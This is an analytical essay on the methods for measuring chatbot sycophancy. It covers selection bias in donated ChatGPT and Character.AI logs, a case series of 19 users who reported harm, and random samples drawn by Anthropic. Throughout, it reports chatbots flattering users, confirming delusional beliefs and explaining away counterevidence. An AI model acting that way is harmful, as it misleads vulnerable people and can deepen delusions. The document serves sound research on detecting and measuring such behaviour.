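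ChatGPT has little occasion to flatter people who ask it to answer a survey for them. If none of these survey conversations were sycophantic and 9% of the others were, the measured rate would be 8.4%. The effect would vary greatly between donors, because 5% of the workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions.

Screening can have the opposite effect and raise the rate. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026) included only people who regularly used ChatGPT or Claude for personal or subjective questions and had more than 50 conversations. That suits a study of how people seek personal guidance, but it favors conversations on a subject where sycophancy is common. If advice made up 30% of these people's conversations instead of 10%, the rate in the running example would rise from 9% to 17%, even if the chatbot treated them like everyone else.

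Researchers usually know too little about people who decline to donate to compare them with donors. In *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), survey respondents who donated their Character.AI logs differed from those who did not, and the researchers corrected for this statistically.

### People who donated twice

Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues could make such a comparison for a later request. In summer 2026 they asked the 767 people who had already donated ChatGPT histories to share their Prolific submission records too. They received records from 425 people and compared this group with the other 342, whose ChatGPT histories they also had.

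People who donated again had used ChatGPT about as often as those who didn't. The median was 0.252 conversations a day for repeat donors and 0.259 for the others, and both groups had a median of 1.18 prompts a day. Repeat donors were slightly more likely to have used ChatGPT for over a year (63.8% against 58.8%), but differences in how long people had used it were not significant after correction for multiple tests. Differences in age, gender, ethnicity and country were also small.

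This is reassuring about the second donation but provides little evidence about the first, because everyone in the comparison had already handed over their private conversations. The second request was for a list of completed studies, which most people would probably find less sensitive. Both groups exclude the 2,117 people who qualified for the original study but didn't donate, who may include those with the most private histories.

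The comparison also measured only how much people used ChatGPT, not what they discussed or how it replied. Two people who each start a conversation every four days can get sycophantic replies at very different rates if one asks about spreadsheets and the other about a divorce.

### Sycophancy scores in donated histories

Moore and colleagues' study of people who reported harm from chatbots appears to be the only published study that gives a sycophancy rate for donated histories. Research on the four-country collection has covered conversation topics, privacy and, in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (2026), the safety of medical answers.

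*Depression Symptoms and Relational Patterns in 187k ChatGPT Histories* (Sehgal, Folk and colleagues, 2026) has the closest result. It covers 766 donors, apparently from the same group that received the second request, who had also completed a questionnaire about recent depression symptoms. GPT-4o-mini rated conversations from 1 to 5 on the eight items of the Social Sycophancy Scale. The average total was 3.83 for people with few symptoms and 3.86 for those with at least moderate symptoms.

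These scores don't measure what share of conversations were sycophantic. Some items measure enthusiasm, and a chatbot can be enthusiastic without misleading anyone. Uncritical agreement, which is closer to sycophancy in the sense of lost candour, averaged only 1.42 in the group with few symptoms. Obsequiousness scored 3.45 and excitement 3.80. The total is hard to interpret because it is higher than all three scores and so can't be their average. Sehgal, Folk and colleagues also describe the model's labels as exploratory and unvalidated.

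The rated conversations weren't a random sample either. They included all 23,257 conversations about health or mental health but only 1,000 others, so these topics made up 96% of the rated conversations, compared with 12% of the full collection.

The study helps show how the choice of donors could affect a sycophancy rate. Conversations from people with more symptoms scored slightly higher for uncritical agreement, but the difference was no longer significant once the researchers adjusted for topic, model and other factors. These people discussed mental health in 5.7% of their conversations, against 3.1% for the others. If a study attracted too many distressed people, its sycophancy rate would therefore probably shift mainly because of the mix of topics. The shift could be small, because increasing the share of such people from 25% to 51% would raise the average share of mental health conversations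 only from 3.8% to 4.4%.

A proper estimate would require labelling a random sample of each donor's conversations, but outsiders can't easily get the data. Karnam and colleagues don't share InVivoGPT with third parties and plan to delete it within three years of finishing their research. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella promise controlled access for academics. Caution is reasonable because even after Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which donors described themselves, a language model could often infer a donor's country and gender from the rest.

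## Character.AI logs: correcting for which survey respondents donated

On Character.AI, people chat with bots that play fictional characters, mentors or romantic partners. *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, first circulated as *The Rise of AI Companions*) used a detailed survey of Character.AI users, including those who did not donate their chat logs, to correct for who had donated. Most donation studies lack such data on non-donors. The study examined well-being and did not measure how common sycophancy was, but researchers could apply the same kind of correction to a sycophancy rate.

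### How the study collected the logs

Of 2,836 people who enrolled, 1,417 met the entry rules and 1,131 completed the survey, which paid $4. All were adults in the United States. Only 237 of those who completed the survey, or 21%, also donated chat logs, for which the study paid $20.

Donors installed a Chrome extension that exported their conversations to a file on their own computer. They could review the file and redact anything sensitive before uploading it at the end of the survey. They also chose which conversations to include, unlike the people who exported whole ChatGPT histories. Selection therefore affected both who donated and what they kept in the file, and a correction based on the survey can address only who donated.

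The donors supplied 4,664 sessions with 464,687 messages, about 100 per session. If the chatbot wrote half of those 100 messages and 1% of its messages were sycophantic, as in the earlier example, about 40% of sessions of that length would contain at least one sycophantic message.

Zhang and colleagues report that 80.3% of donated sessions involved emotional and social support, but this figure probably counts people, not sessions. An earlier version of the paper gives percentages for six topics, and all six correspond to whole numbers out of 244, which is close to the number of donors but far below the number of sessions. If so, a user who sought support in one of twenty sessions would count as much as one who sought it in all twenty.

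### Who donated

Zhang and colleagues used logistic regression to estimate how each trait was related to donating while holding the others constant. Five traits were clearly associated with donating. The last column shows how the odds of donating change when the trait rises by one unit, or when someone is single rather than in a relationship.

| Trait | Coefficient | 95% interval | Odds multiplied by |
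|---|---|---|---|
| Longer use of Character.AI | 0.25 | 0.09 to 0.42 | 1.28 |
| More self-disclosure | 0.38 | 0.20 to 0.57 | 1.46 |
| Single | 0.40 | 0.09 to 0.72 | 1.49 |
| More intense interaction | −0.57 | −0.75 to −0.38 | 0.57 |
| Higher well-being | −0.19 | −0.32 to −0.07 | 0.83 |

For someone with the average 21% chance of donating, one more unit of self-disclosure would raise the chance to about 28%, and one more unit of intensity would lower it to about 13%. The traits are measured on different scales, so the coefficients don't show which trait matters most. Using Character.AI mainly for companionship had no clear association with donating (−0.02), but the interval (−0.51 to 0.44) is consistent with a sizeable effect in either direction.

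The paper's text describes donors as having higher interaction intensity than non-donors, but its regression table and the table's caption show the opposite. The supplement to the journal version, *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* (2026), repeats the contradiction. The table is more likely to be right, because less intense users were also more likely to return for a later survey by the same team.

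The effects of these differences on a sycophancy estimate have to be inferred. People who disclose more probably have more conversations in which a chatbot can validate them, so their overrepresentation would raise the estimated rate. People with lower well-being may seek reassurance more often, which would also raise it. Favouring long-standing users could have a mixed effect, as with InVivoGPT's activity rule. The effect of being single is hard to guess because single people may have more romantic role play with the chatbot but fewer quarrels with a partner to ask about.

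The shortage of intense users would probably lower the donors' sycophancy rate. The intensity scale covers daily time on the site, whether people would be sorry to lose the chatbots, and how many of them they trust with private matters. If flattery helps create this attachment, the people flattered most are underrepresented. Someone one unit above average on both intensity and self-disclosure would have about an 18% chance of donating, slightly below average. The five associations therefore don't show whether the donors' sycophancy rate would be too high or too low.

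### How the Heckman model works

To correct for donation, Zhang and colleagues used a selection model developed by the economist James Heckman in the 1970s. It has two equations. Applied to sycophancy, they would be:

donation score = a + b × traits + u

sycophancy rate = c + d × traits + e

A person donates if the donation score is above zero. The traits come from the survey, and u and e stand for everything the survey didn't measure. If people whose chatbots flatter them are more willing to donate than others with the same survey answers, u and e are positively correlated. Donors then have a higher sycophancy rate than non-donors with the same traits, and an ordinary regression on the donors would overestimate the rate for respondents as a whole.

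The model assumes that u and e follow a joint normal distribution, the two-variable version of the bell curve. Under that assumption, the average rate among donors with given traits is

c + d × traits + ρ × σ × λ

where ρ is the correlation between u and e, and σ is the standard deviation of e. The last factor, λ, is the inverse Mills ratio. For a person whose predicted donation score is s, it equals φ(s)/Φ(s), where φ is the height of the standard bell curve at s and Φ is the area to its left, which is also the person's chance of donating.

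The ratio falls as the predicted chance of donating rises, from about 1.75 at 10% to 1.37 at 21%, 0.80 at 50% and 0.2 at 90%. Someone who donates despite a low predicted chance must have had a strong reason that the survey missed. If such reasons are related to sycophancy, that person's rate needs a larger correction.

Suppose people with the same traits have sycophancy rates averaging 9%, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and ρ is 0.3. If 21% of them donate, the donors' average will be too high by 0.3 × 10 × 1.37, or 4.1 points, so the average rate in the donated logs will be about 13%.

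Researchers can fit the model in two steps. First, they use the survey answers of donors and non-donors to estimate each person's chance of donating, and calculate λ for each donor. Then they regress the donors' sycophancy rates on their traits and λ. The coefficient on λ estimates ρ × σ. To estimate the average rate for everyone surveyed, they predict each respondent's rate from the fitted regression without the λ term, then average the predictions.

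### Separating selection from everything else

The second step works well only if something affects the chance of donating but has no other connection with the sycophancy rate. A randomly assigned payment would be a good candidate. Suppose researchers offer a random half of the respondents a small sum and 10% donate, and they offer the other half more and 40% donate. Because the groups are random, the true average sycophancy rate should be the same in both, say 9%.

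With ρ × σ at 3 points, as before, donors in the low-paid group would average 14.3% and those in the high-paid group 11.9%. This 2.4-point gap comes from selection. Dividing it by the difference in λ (1.75 − 0.97) gives roughly 3 points for ρ × σ, and subtracting 3 × 1.75 from 14.3% recovers the true 9%. The payment can't have influenced conversations that took place before it was offered, but it might affect how much people redact.

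Zhang and colleagues had no such variable. They calculated λ from a donation equation that used only length of use, gender, age and relationship status, all of which also appeared in the equation for well-being. The model could separate λ's effect from the effects of these traits only because λ follows a curve while the traits enter as straight lines, so the result depends heavily on the assumed bell curve. The donation equation also left out self-disclosure, intensity and well-being, although all three had predicted donation in the logistic regression.

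### What the corrected results showed

After the correction, people whose donated chats contained more companionship had lower well-being, with a coefficient of −0.27 (95% interval −0.43 to −0.11) in the model that also included social network size. The survey's measures of companionship were also associated with lower well-being. The corrected model for self-disclosure did not converge, meaning the software found no stable solution.

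The well-being model also uses the method in an unusual way. Heckman's model is normally for outcomes that are missing for some people, but everyone in the survey had answered the well-being questions. The non-donors lacked the chat data used to predict well-being. Another model in the paper is a closer parallel to estimating a sycophancy rate, because its outcome, the share of a person's sessions that involved companionship, is known only for donors.

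In both cases, the correction left the overall level very uncertain. The table compares the corrected models' intercepts with those of similar models that used survey descriptions of companionship.

| Outcome | Source of companionship measure | Intercept | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companionship | Survey, 1,131 people | 0.52 | 0.42 to 0.63 |
| Companionship | Chats, 237 donors, corrected | 0.68 | −1.86 to 3.22 |
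| Well-being (1 to 7) | Survey, 1,131 people | 4.50 | 4.25 to 4.75 |
| Well-being (1 to 7) | Chats, 237 donors, corrected | 3.94 | 0.53 to 7.36 |

An intercept is the model's prediction for someone with a zero on every predictor, including age, so it doesn't describe a real group. The same is true of intercepts in the survey models, but their intervals are 14 to 24 times narrower. The smaller sample, 237 people instead of 1,131, would explain a factor of only about two. Much of the remaining uncertainty probably comes from estimating λ separately from traits that nearly determine it.

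This matters more for sycophancy than it did for the study's own question. Zhang and colleagues wanted to know whether well-being falls as companionship rises, and they could estimate that slope fairly precisely. The prevalence of sycophancy is a level rather than a slope, and an interval wider than the whole range of possible values would be useless for estimating it.

Zhang and colleagues don't report the estimated correlation between the errors or the coefficient on λ, so readers can't tell how strong the estimated hidden selection was.

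### A follow-up with a better predictor

The team had a stronger basis for the correction in a later study of who returned for a second survey. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, probably including many from the earlier study, and invited them back about a year later. 439 returned, largely because 59.5% of the original group were no longer active on Prolific, where the team had recruited them.

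The number of Prolific tasks a person had completed to researchers' satisfaction strongly predicted whether they returned (0.70, interval 0.56 to 0.85). It was not used to predict later chatbot use, so it could serve the same purpose as the random payment in the example above. The estimated error correlations were 0.29 for interaction intensity, 0.37 for companionship and 0.31 for self-disclosure. These positive correlations indicate that people who returned for reasons not captured in the model also tended to use chatbots more intensely and personally than their earlier answers predicted.

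These correlations are a rough guide to how strong hidden selection might be, but they concern returning to a survey rather than donating private chats. They also depend on the assumption that experience on Prolific has no separate link to chatbot use. That would be doubtful in a study of ChatGPT, because the most experienced Prolific workers may also have the most conversations in which they used it to answer surveys.

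A normal distribution fits sycophancy rates poorly. If rates were normally distributed with a mean of 9% and a standard deviation of 10 points, about 18% of people would have a rate below zero. Researchers could transform the rates or use a version of the model for yes/no outcomes, but they would still have to assume how the hidden reasons for donating relate to sycophancy.

### Weighting donors by their chance of donating

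Inverse-probability weighting is a simpler alternative. Researchers use the survey answers to estimate each respondent's chance of donating, then weight each donor by one divided by that chance. A donor with a 10% chance counts as ten people, and a donor with a 50% chance counts as two.

Suppose 1,000 people answer a survey. Half confide in the chatbot a lot and receive sycophantic replies in 12% of their conversations, while the other half confide little and receive them in 6%. The true average is 9%. If 30% of the first group and 12% of the second donate, the donors will number 150 and 60, and their unweighted average will be 10.3%. Weighting each group of donors to represent its original 500 people brings the average back to 9%.

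Weighting assumes that people with the same measured traits are equally likely to donate, regardless of their sycophancy rate. If the more flattered people in each group are more likely to donate, so that the donors' rates are 14% and 8%, weighting gives 11%, which is too high. A larger survey with the same questions would not remove the error. The Heckman model allows for this hidden selection, but it relies on assumptions that researchers can't fully test with the data.

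Weighting the Character.AI logs would make fuller use of the survey, because researchers could include self-disclosure, intensity and well-being when estimating each person's chance of donating. The weighted estimate would probably be much more stable than the corrected intercepts above, unless a few donors had very small chances of donating and therefore very large weights. If a Heckman model with a good outside variable then gave a clearly different rate, that would suggest hidden selection. Neither method can correct for the absence of people who could never have donated, such as those unable to use the Chrome extension, or for what donors redacted.

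### Surveying people before asking for logs

Both methods depend on knowing something about the people who decline. Researchers should survey everyone they invite before asking for logs, and pay for the survey separately so that people who don't want to donate still complete it. They should ask about things likely to be related to sycophancy, such as how often people seek personal advice from the chatbot and how often it disagrees with them. Randomly varying the payment for logs would supply the outside variable that the Character.AI study lacked.

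In the Character.AI study, 286 eligible people never completed the survey, so results corrected using the survey answers can describe at most the 1,131 who did. Extending those results to all the platform's users would also require weighting to known population shares.

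## Chat logs from 19 people who reported harm

Moore and colleagues studied delusional spirals using chat logs from people who said a chatbot had harmed them, or from those people's families. They found markers of sycophancy in more than 80% of the chatbots' messages. These conversations were already known to have gone badly, so the figure is weak evidence of how common sycophancy is in ordinary use. Without logs from unharmed users, nobody can tell how much sycophancy adds to the risk of harm.

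### Recruitment and exclusions

Between September 2025 and January 2026, the researchers ran an online survey about whether chatbots could unintentionally cause harm, and invited people to upload their logs. They also received logs through the Human Line Project, a support organisation for people who have suffered emotional harm from AI. Journalists referred some participants after investigating their stories. These investigations make it more likely that the events were real, but the journalists probably favoured dramatic cases.

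People who still believe what a chatbot told them have little reason to answer a survey about harm. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026), clinicians coded 185 written reports to the same organisation, 95 from the affected people and 90 from relatives, partners and others who knew them. Loss of insight, the inability to recognise one's beliefs as delusional, was 37.9 percentage points more common in the reports from people who knew the affected person. A set of logs from people who report their own harm may therefore leave out many who are still deluded.

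Moore and colleagues excluded eight logs in languages other than English, some files they could not read, and logs without evidence of delusions. They defined such evidence by their own "delusional" codes, half of which describe the chatbot's messages. One of these codes applies when the chatbot endorses an implausible belief. If such an endorsement counted as evidence, the researchers selected logs partly for behaviour close to sycophancy.

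They also developed the codes from these logs, starting with 53 and keeping 28, partly based on how often each behaviour occurred. Some of the rates are therefore high partly because the codes were chosen for behaviours common in these logs, and the same behaviours would probably be less common in other people's conversations.

### What the 80% measures

The logs contain 391,562 messages, but the 80% refers only to those the chatbots wrote. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (Mehta, Moore and colleagues, 2026) reports 209,526 chatbot messages in the same 19 people's logs. A message seems to count as sycophantic if a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, found at least one of six behaviours in it. The last column of the table shows how often, in a test, a majority of three human coders agreed with the model when it applied a code.

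| Code | What the chatbot does | Share of messages, average participant | Labels that humans confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive affirmation | Praises, encourages or reassures the user | 65.0% | 15 of 18 |
| Grand significance | Calls the user or their ideas historic, cosmic or destined | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |
| Reflective summary | Restates what the user said | 36.3% | 3 of 9 |
| Unique connection | Claims a bond with the user that others lack | 7.7% | 7 of 11 |
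| Others' admiration | Says other people admire the user, or will | 3.6% | 0 of 2 |
| Dismissed counterevidence | Explains away evidence against the story | 2.7% | None in the test |

The most common code includes deserved praise, so "You're on the right track" counts even when the user is right. It also includes reflective summaries, which may only show that the chatbot has understood the question. The 80% therefore covers much more than sycophancy, if sycophancy means flattery at the expense of accuracy or candour. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that several of their codes also describe behaviour in conversations without delusions.

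The paper's text lists all six codes as sycophancy, but its frequency table puts "unique connection" under "relationships". This may help explain the gap between the paper's two overall figures, more than 80% and more than 70%. Including "unique connection" could raise the average by up to 7.7 points. Averaging by participant instead of by message probably matters less, because it changes the rates of the three most common codes by less than two points.

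The model's mistakes also tended to raise the rate. In a random set of 280 messages, ten for each of the 28 codes, the model applied the code being tested to 49 messages, while the human majority applied it to 25. If humans would confirm 15 of every 18 positive affirmations the model found throughout the logs, the rate for that code would fall from 65% to about 54%. But 18 messages are too few for a reliable correction, and the humans often disagreed with each other. Their agreement on grand significance was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.17). Moore and colleagues recommend using the model only for broad statistics or to find messages for people to check.

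### Two people supplied almost half the messages

The largest log has 121,415 messages and the second largest has 67,759, together 48% of the total. The five smallest logs each consist of a single conversation and together have 3,406 messages, less than 1% of the total. In an average that weights participants equally, those five people have 26% of the weight.

This imbalance matters most for romantic messages. Romantic messages make up 21.5% of all chatbot messages, using Mehta and colleagues' count as the denominator, which is more than twice the average share across participants.

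The logs also differ in how they were selected. Someone who uploads one conversation has probably chosen the one that went wrong, whereas the largest log, with 984 conversations, may include many ordinary requests. If everyone had shared a more complete history, the average rate of sycophancy could be lower even if the chatbots behaved the same. About 81% of the messages with a known model came from conversations with GPT-4o, so the results mostly describe that model.

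### Selection on the outcome

Researchers select on the outcome when they choose cases because of how those cases ended. All 19 participants showed signs of delusion, so the outcome doesn't vary within the study. Their shared use of a chatbot therefore doesn't show that chatbots cause delusions, any more than their shared use of English shows that English does.

In medicine, such a collection is called a case series. Researchers can't use it to calculate the absolute risk of an outcome or the relative risk between groups, as *Clarifying the distinction between case series and cohort studies in systematic reviews* explains. To learn whether sycophancy is linked to harm, they also need to know how common it is in the chats of similar users who came to no harm.

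A hypothetical example shows how much that missing rate matters. Suppose that 10 in every 100,000 users are harmed, and that 80% of those harmed are "heavily flattered", meaning that most of the chatbot messages they receive are sycophantic. This 80% is a share of users, whereas the study's figure is a share of messages.

| Heavily flattered among unharmed users | Harmed per 100,000 heavily flattered users | Harmed per 100,000 other users | Ratio of the two risks |
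|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40 | 2.5 | 16 |
| 50% | 16 | 4 | 4 |
| 80% | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| 90% | 8.9 | 20 | 0.4 |

In the first row, 20,000 of every 100,000 users are heavily flattered. They include 8 of the 10 harmed users, a rate of 40 per 100,000. The other 2 are among the remaining 80,000 users. In the third row, heavy flattery is equally common among harmed and unharmed users, so it has no link with harm. In the last row, heavily flattered users are harmed less often than others. Even with the strongest link in the table, 99.96% of heavily flattered users are not harmed.

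The rate among unharmed users could also be high. In the donated histories that Sehgal, Folk and colleagues studied, ChatGPT scored high for excitement even with people who had few depression symptoms. If GPT-4o was enthusiastic with nearly everyone, much of the 80% may reflect how the model usually wrote.

The reports that Morrin and colleagues studied also lack a comparison group of unharmed users. Of the 102 reports with clear delusions, 50 described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. The true share may be higher, because people wrote brief accounts from memory and may have left this out. Morrin and colleagues present their findings as an early warning signal, not as evidence of prevalence or cause.

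In the cases for which Morrin and colleagues had dates, most of the harm began between April and September 2025, around and after the faulty GPT-4o update. They note that this may only reflect growing use of chatbots. To distinguish the effect of the update from that of growing use, researchers would need the number of harmed users per million users in each period.

### What the harmful cases can show

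Moore and colleagues wanted to describe delusional conversations, and severe cases are too rare to study in a small random sample. OpenAI reported possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users active in a given week and in 0.01% of messages. At those rates, a random sample of 10,000 messages would contain about one message with such signs. Researchers would need a sample of about 27,000 users to expect 19 people with them, and many of those 19 might have become ill for reasons unrelated to the chatbot. Severe distortion of users' beliefs is also rare in Anthropic's random samples of Claude conversations.

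Researchers can also compare messages within the harmful logs. Moore and colleagues found that conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, after the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages at a similar point. This finding is useful for deciding what to monitor, but it doesn't show that romance prolonged the conversations. People who were already attached to the chatbot may have talked longer and written more romantic messages.

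Mehta and colleagues modelled how delusional messages from the user and the chatbot changed the odds of later ones from each side. A model in which chatbots influenced users fitted the logs significantly better than one without that influence. But the largest accumulated effect came from chatbots continuing their own earlier delusional statements, so making a chatbot less agreeable might not be enough if it still repeats what it said before.

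The order of messages is stronger evidence of influence than a simple count, but something outside the logs, such as lost sleep, could affect both a user's messages and the chatbot's replies. The analysis also includes only people who became deluded, so it can't show how often the same pattern occurs without leading to harm.

### The comparison group that would be needed

A case-control study could estimate the link between sycophancy and harm without following millions of users. Researchers would collect logs from harmed users (cases) and unharmed users (controls), then compare how much sycophancy each group received. *Study Design in Clinical and Epidemiologic Research* says controls should be people who would have counted as cases if they had been harmed. If the cases are adults who used ChatGPT in 2025 and could have learned of the study through a support organisation, the controls should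 come from the same population.

Researchers would need to collect and label both groups' logs in the same way. Comparing single conversations chosen by harmed users with the full histories of paid volunteers could produce a difference even if the chatbot had treated everyone alike. The two groups should also be similar in age, mental health history, the models they used and when they used them.

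A test of whether sycophancy causes harm should use only messages from before the harm began. Once people are deluded, they may write messages that draw more agreement from the chatbot, so sycophancy could be a result of the delusion as well as a cause. Matching people by how long they used the chatbot would hide part of the effect of flattery if flattery causes harm by keeping people in conversation.

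A case-control study usually reports an odds ratio. In the second row of the invented table, the odds of being heavily flattered are 80 to 20 among harmed users and 50 to 50 among the others, a ratio of 4. When harm is rare, this is close to the ratio of the risks, as *Tutorials in population neuroimaging* explains. To calculate the absolute risk, researchers would also need the overall rate of harm.

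Nineteen cases would give a very imprecise estimate. Suppose 15 of them were heavily flattered, compared with 10 of 19 controls. The odds ratio would be 3.4, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.8 to 14. With ten times as many controls and the same proportions, the interval would still run from about 1.1 to 10.5. Finding more harmed users would therefore improve the estimate more than adding controls indefinitely.

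Hospital records are another source of cases. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at an American medical centre. They found 28 patients whose psychosis had worsened with chatbot use and 17 with a psychotic disorder who had used AI without this effect. AI use coincided with a first psychotic episode in 60.7% of the first group and 17.6% of the second.

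This comparison suggests who may be vulnerable, but the researchers had doctors' notes rather than chat logs, so they couldn't compare the chatbots' replies. A practical next step would be to ask both groups for their logs, which would show whether sycophancy is linked to worsening among people with psychotic disorders, but not how often it harms other users.

AI companies could build much larger comparison groups from their own records. Moore and colleagues ask them to share data on confirmed harm and on worrying conversations that did not lead to reported harm. The worrying conversations could help researchers explain why some cases become worse than others. Researchers would still need ordinary controls, because if the worrying conversations were also very sycophantic, comparing them with the harmful ones would make the link between sycophancy and harm look weaker than it is.

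### The same codes in later work

No published study appears to have applied the codes to ordinary chat logs. The closest follow-up, *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), used 16 of the codes to test how newer models respond to the harmful conversations. The researchers took short extracts from 18 participants' logs, choosing ones that clearly showed the behaviour they wanted to test. They then gave each model the conversation up to one of the user's messages and labelled its reply.

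The original replies in these extracts had a sycophancy rate of 62.2%. The rate fell to 35.5% when the researchers reran GPT-4o on the same conversations, although GPT-4o had written most of the original replies. They expected a fall because they had chosen extracts where the original chatbot behaved badly, and a new reply to the same message will often be better. Moore, Mock and colleagues add that the original chatbots may also have used memories, hidden instructions or slightly different versions of the model.

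The 62.2% can't be compared directly with the 80%, which is the share of messages with at least one sycophancy code. The 62.2% combines the rates for individual codes, each measured in extracts chosen for that code. The 35.5% doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, because every prompt still comes from a harmful conversation.

Moore and colleagues have released their labelling tool, so a direct comparison would be fairly easy. The teams that hold donated ChatGPT histories could run it on random GPT-4o conversations from the same months and report each code separately. Positive affirmation might be almost as common in those conversations as in the harmful logs. A large difference in grand significance or dismissed counterevidence would be a stronger sign that the harmful conversations were unusual, provided people checked the labels.

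## Random samples drawn by Anthropic and OpenAI

AI companies can randomly sample ordinary conversations that outside researchers don't have. Anthropic has used such a sample to measure sycophancy when people ask Claude for personal guidance, and OpenAI has used one to compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o. Random sampling removes the selection effects caused by users choosing what to share or donate. But each company's figure covers only part of its own traffic, and outsiders can't check the sycophancy labels against the conversations.

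### Why a company can sample at random

A company can list every conversation it stored in a given period and pick some at random. Each conversation on the list is then equally likely to be chosen, regardless of what the chatbot wrote or how private the subject is.

Anthropic's sample of 37,657 guidance conversations has a sycophancy rate of 9%, with a standard margin of error of plus or minus 0.3 percentage points. That margin doesn't account for labelling errors, and the sample can't represent people who use other chatbots.

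### Anthropic's study of personal guidance

*How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (Anthropic, 2026) sampled one million Claude.ai conversations from March and April 2026 and filtered them for unique users, which left about 639,000. A classifier then picked out the 37,657 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives, such as whether to take a job. Requests for facts or general opinions didn't count.

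Another Claude model, Sonnet 4.5, graded the replies on whether Claude pushed back, kept its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of the guidance conversations, including 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Relationships were the subject of 12% of the guidance conversations but accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones. The rate for all subjects other than relationships was about 7%.

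The 9% is a rate within guidance conversations, which made up only 5.9% of the 639,000. The rate for all conversations also depends on the other 94.1%, which the study did not grade:

overall rate = 0.059 × 9% + 0.941 × rate in other conversations

| Sycophancy rate in other conversations | Overall rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.5% |
| 1% | 1.5% |
| 5% | 5.2% |
| 9% | 9.0% |

Quoting 9% as Claude's overall rate assumes that sycophancy is as common in requests for code as in requests for personal guidance. The running example uses 9% this way only for convenience.

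Filtering for unique users also changes what the figure measures. If the researchers kept one conversation per person, someone with ten conversations in the original million counts once, and the figure is no longer the share of all conversations that were sycophantic. Suppose 539,000 people had one conversation each, with a 6% sycophancy rate, and 100,000 heavier users had the remaining 461,000, with a 12% rate. The rate would be 8.8% across the full million but 6.9% after filtering.

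Users pushed back against Claude in 21% of relationship conversations and an average of 15% of conversations on other subjects. Sycophancy appeared in 18% of conversations with pushback and 9% of those without. These figures would give an overall sycophancy rate of about 10%, not the reported 9%, so the 15% may be an average that gives each subject equal weight, regardless of how many conversations it includes.

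Anthropic thinks pressure from users makes Claude more sycophantic. If so, a collection in which users often argue with the chatbot, as they may in ShareChat, would have a higher rate of sycophancy than ordinary traffic. But the effect could be small. If the share of conversations with pushback doubled from 16% to 32%, and the rates of sycophancy with and without pushback stayed the same, the overall rate would rise by 1.4 percentage points.

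Errors by the grader could matter more. Suppose it catches 80% of sycophantic conversations but also flags some of the others by mistake. The true rate is then

true rate = (observed rate − false alarm rate) / (0.80 − false alarm rate)

where the false alarm rate is the share of non-sycophantic conversations that the grader flags. With an observed rate of 9%, the true rate would be 10.1% if the grader flagged 1% of them by mistake, and 5.3% if it flagged 5%. To protect privacy, Anthropic's staff checked the grades by hand only on a small number of conversations that users had sent in as feedback. The grader may be more or less accurate on ordinary conversations.

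### Severe distortion in 1.5 million conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for rarer and more serious problems in 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. They measured "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation would distort a user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgement or take over decisions that should reflect the user's own values. For the risk to beliefs, which they call reality distortion potential, they used four levels:

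| Level | What the chatbot does |
|---|---|
| None | Gives accurate information and corrects misunderstandings |
| Mild | Is sycophantic, or leaves a minor factual error uncorrected |
| Moderate | Validates questionable beliefs, leaves misperceptions unchallenged or gives biased information |
| Severe | Confirms delusional beliefs or gives fabricated information |

Claude Opus 4.5 rated 0.076% of the conversations, or about 1,140, as severe. This rate isn't comparable to the 9% from the guidance study, because much ordinary sycophancy would count as mild here. The severe level also includes fabricated information, which isn't necessarily flattering.

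Among 7,200 conversations rated moderate or severe, sycophantic validation was the most common way in which Claude risked distorting users' beliefs. Most of the 7,200 must have been moderate, since only about 1,140 conversations in the whole sample were severe.

The ranking is also less reliable than the 0.076%. Software grouped similar conversations into 132 clusters, Claude wrote a description of each cluster, and Claude Opus 4.5 coded the descriptions. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), which covers later studies with the same tool, warns that such descriptions tend to overstate problems and may, for example, label simple agreement "uncritical sycophancy". It advises against using clusters to measure how often a behaviour occurs. This warning doesn't apply to the 0.076%, because Opus rated those conversations one at a time.

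That rate has other sources of error. Before Opus rated the conversations, a smaller model screened out those that seemed irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious intent. In a test, the screen kept almost 90% of the conversations with a moderate or severe problem. If it removed a tenth of the severe ones, the true rate would be about 0.084%.

Opus's ratings were within one level of a human's in more than 95% of test cases, but an error of one level is enough to turn a moderate case into a severe one. Moderate cases were at least five times as common as severe ones, so if Opus had rated one in twenty of them as severe, those errors would account for about 300 of the 1,140 conversations rated severe.

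The mix of subjects can also greatly affect a company's overall rate. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe disempowerment potential of some kind, compared with about 5% of those about health and less than 1% of those about software development, which made up about 40% of the traffic. A chatbot that behaved exactly like Claude but had fewer programmers among its users would probably have a higher overall rate.

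### Conversations that users rated

Claude users can give a reply a thumbs up or thumbs down, which sends the conversation to Anthropic. The company keeps these conversations longer than ordinary ones, so Sharma and colleagues used more than 500,000 of them to study changes between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%.

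The rise may not have happened in ordinary traffic, because people's reasons for rating conversations can change. Sharma and colleagues point out that users may complain less about basic failures as models improve. Suppose 100 rated conversations include 5 with harmful validation and 45 complaints about failed tasks. If a better model cuts the complaints to 15, harmful validation rises from 5% to 7.1% of rated conversations, although it's no more common than before. A shift towards riskier subjects can't explain the whole increase, because the rates also rose within those subjects.

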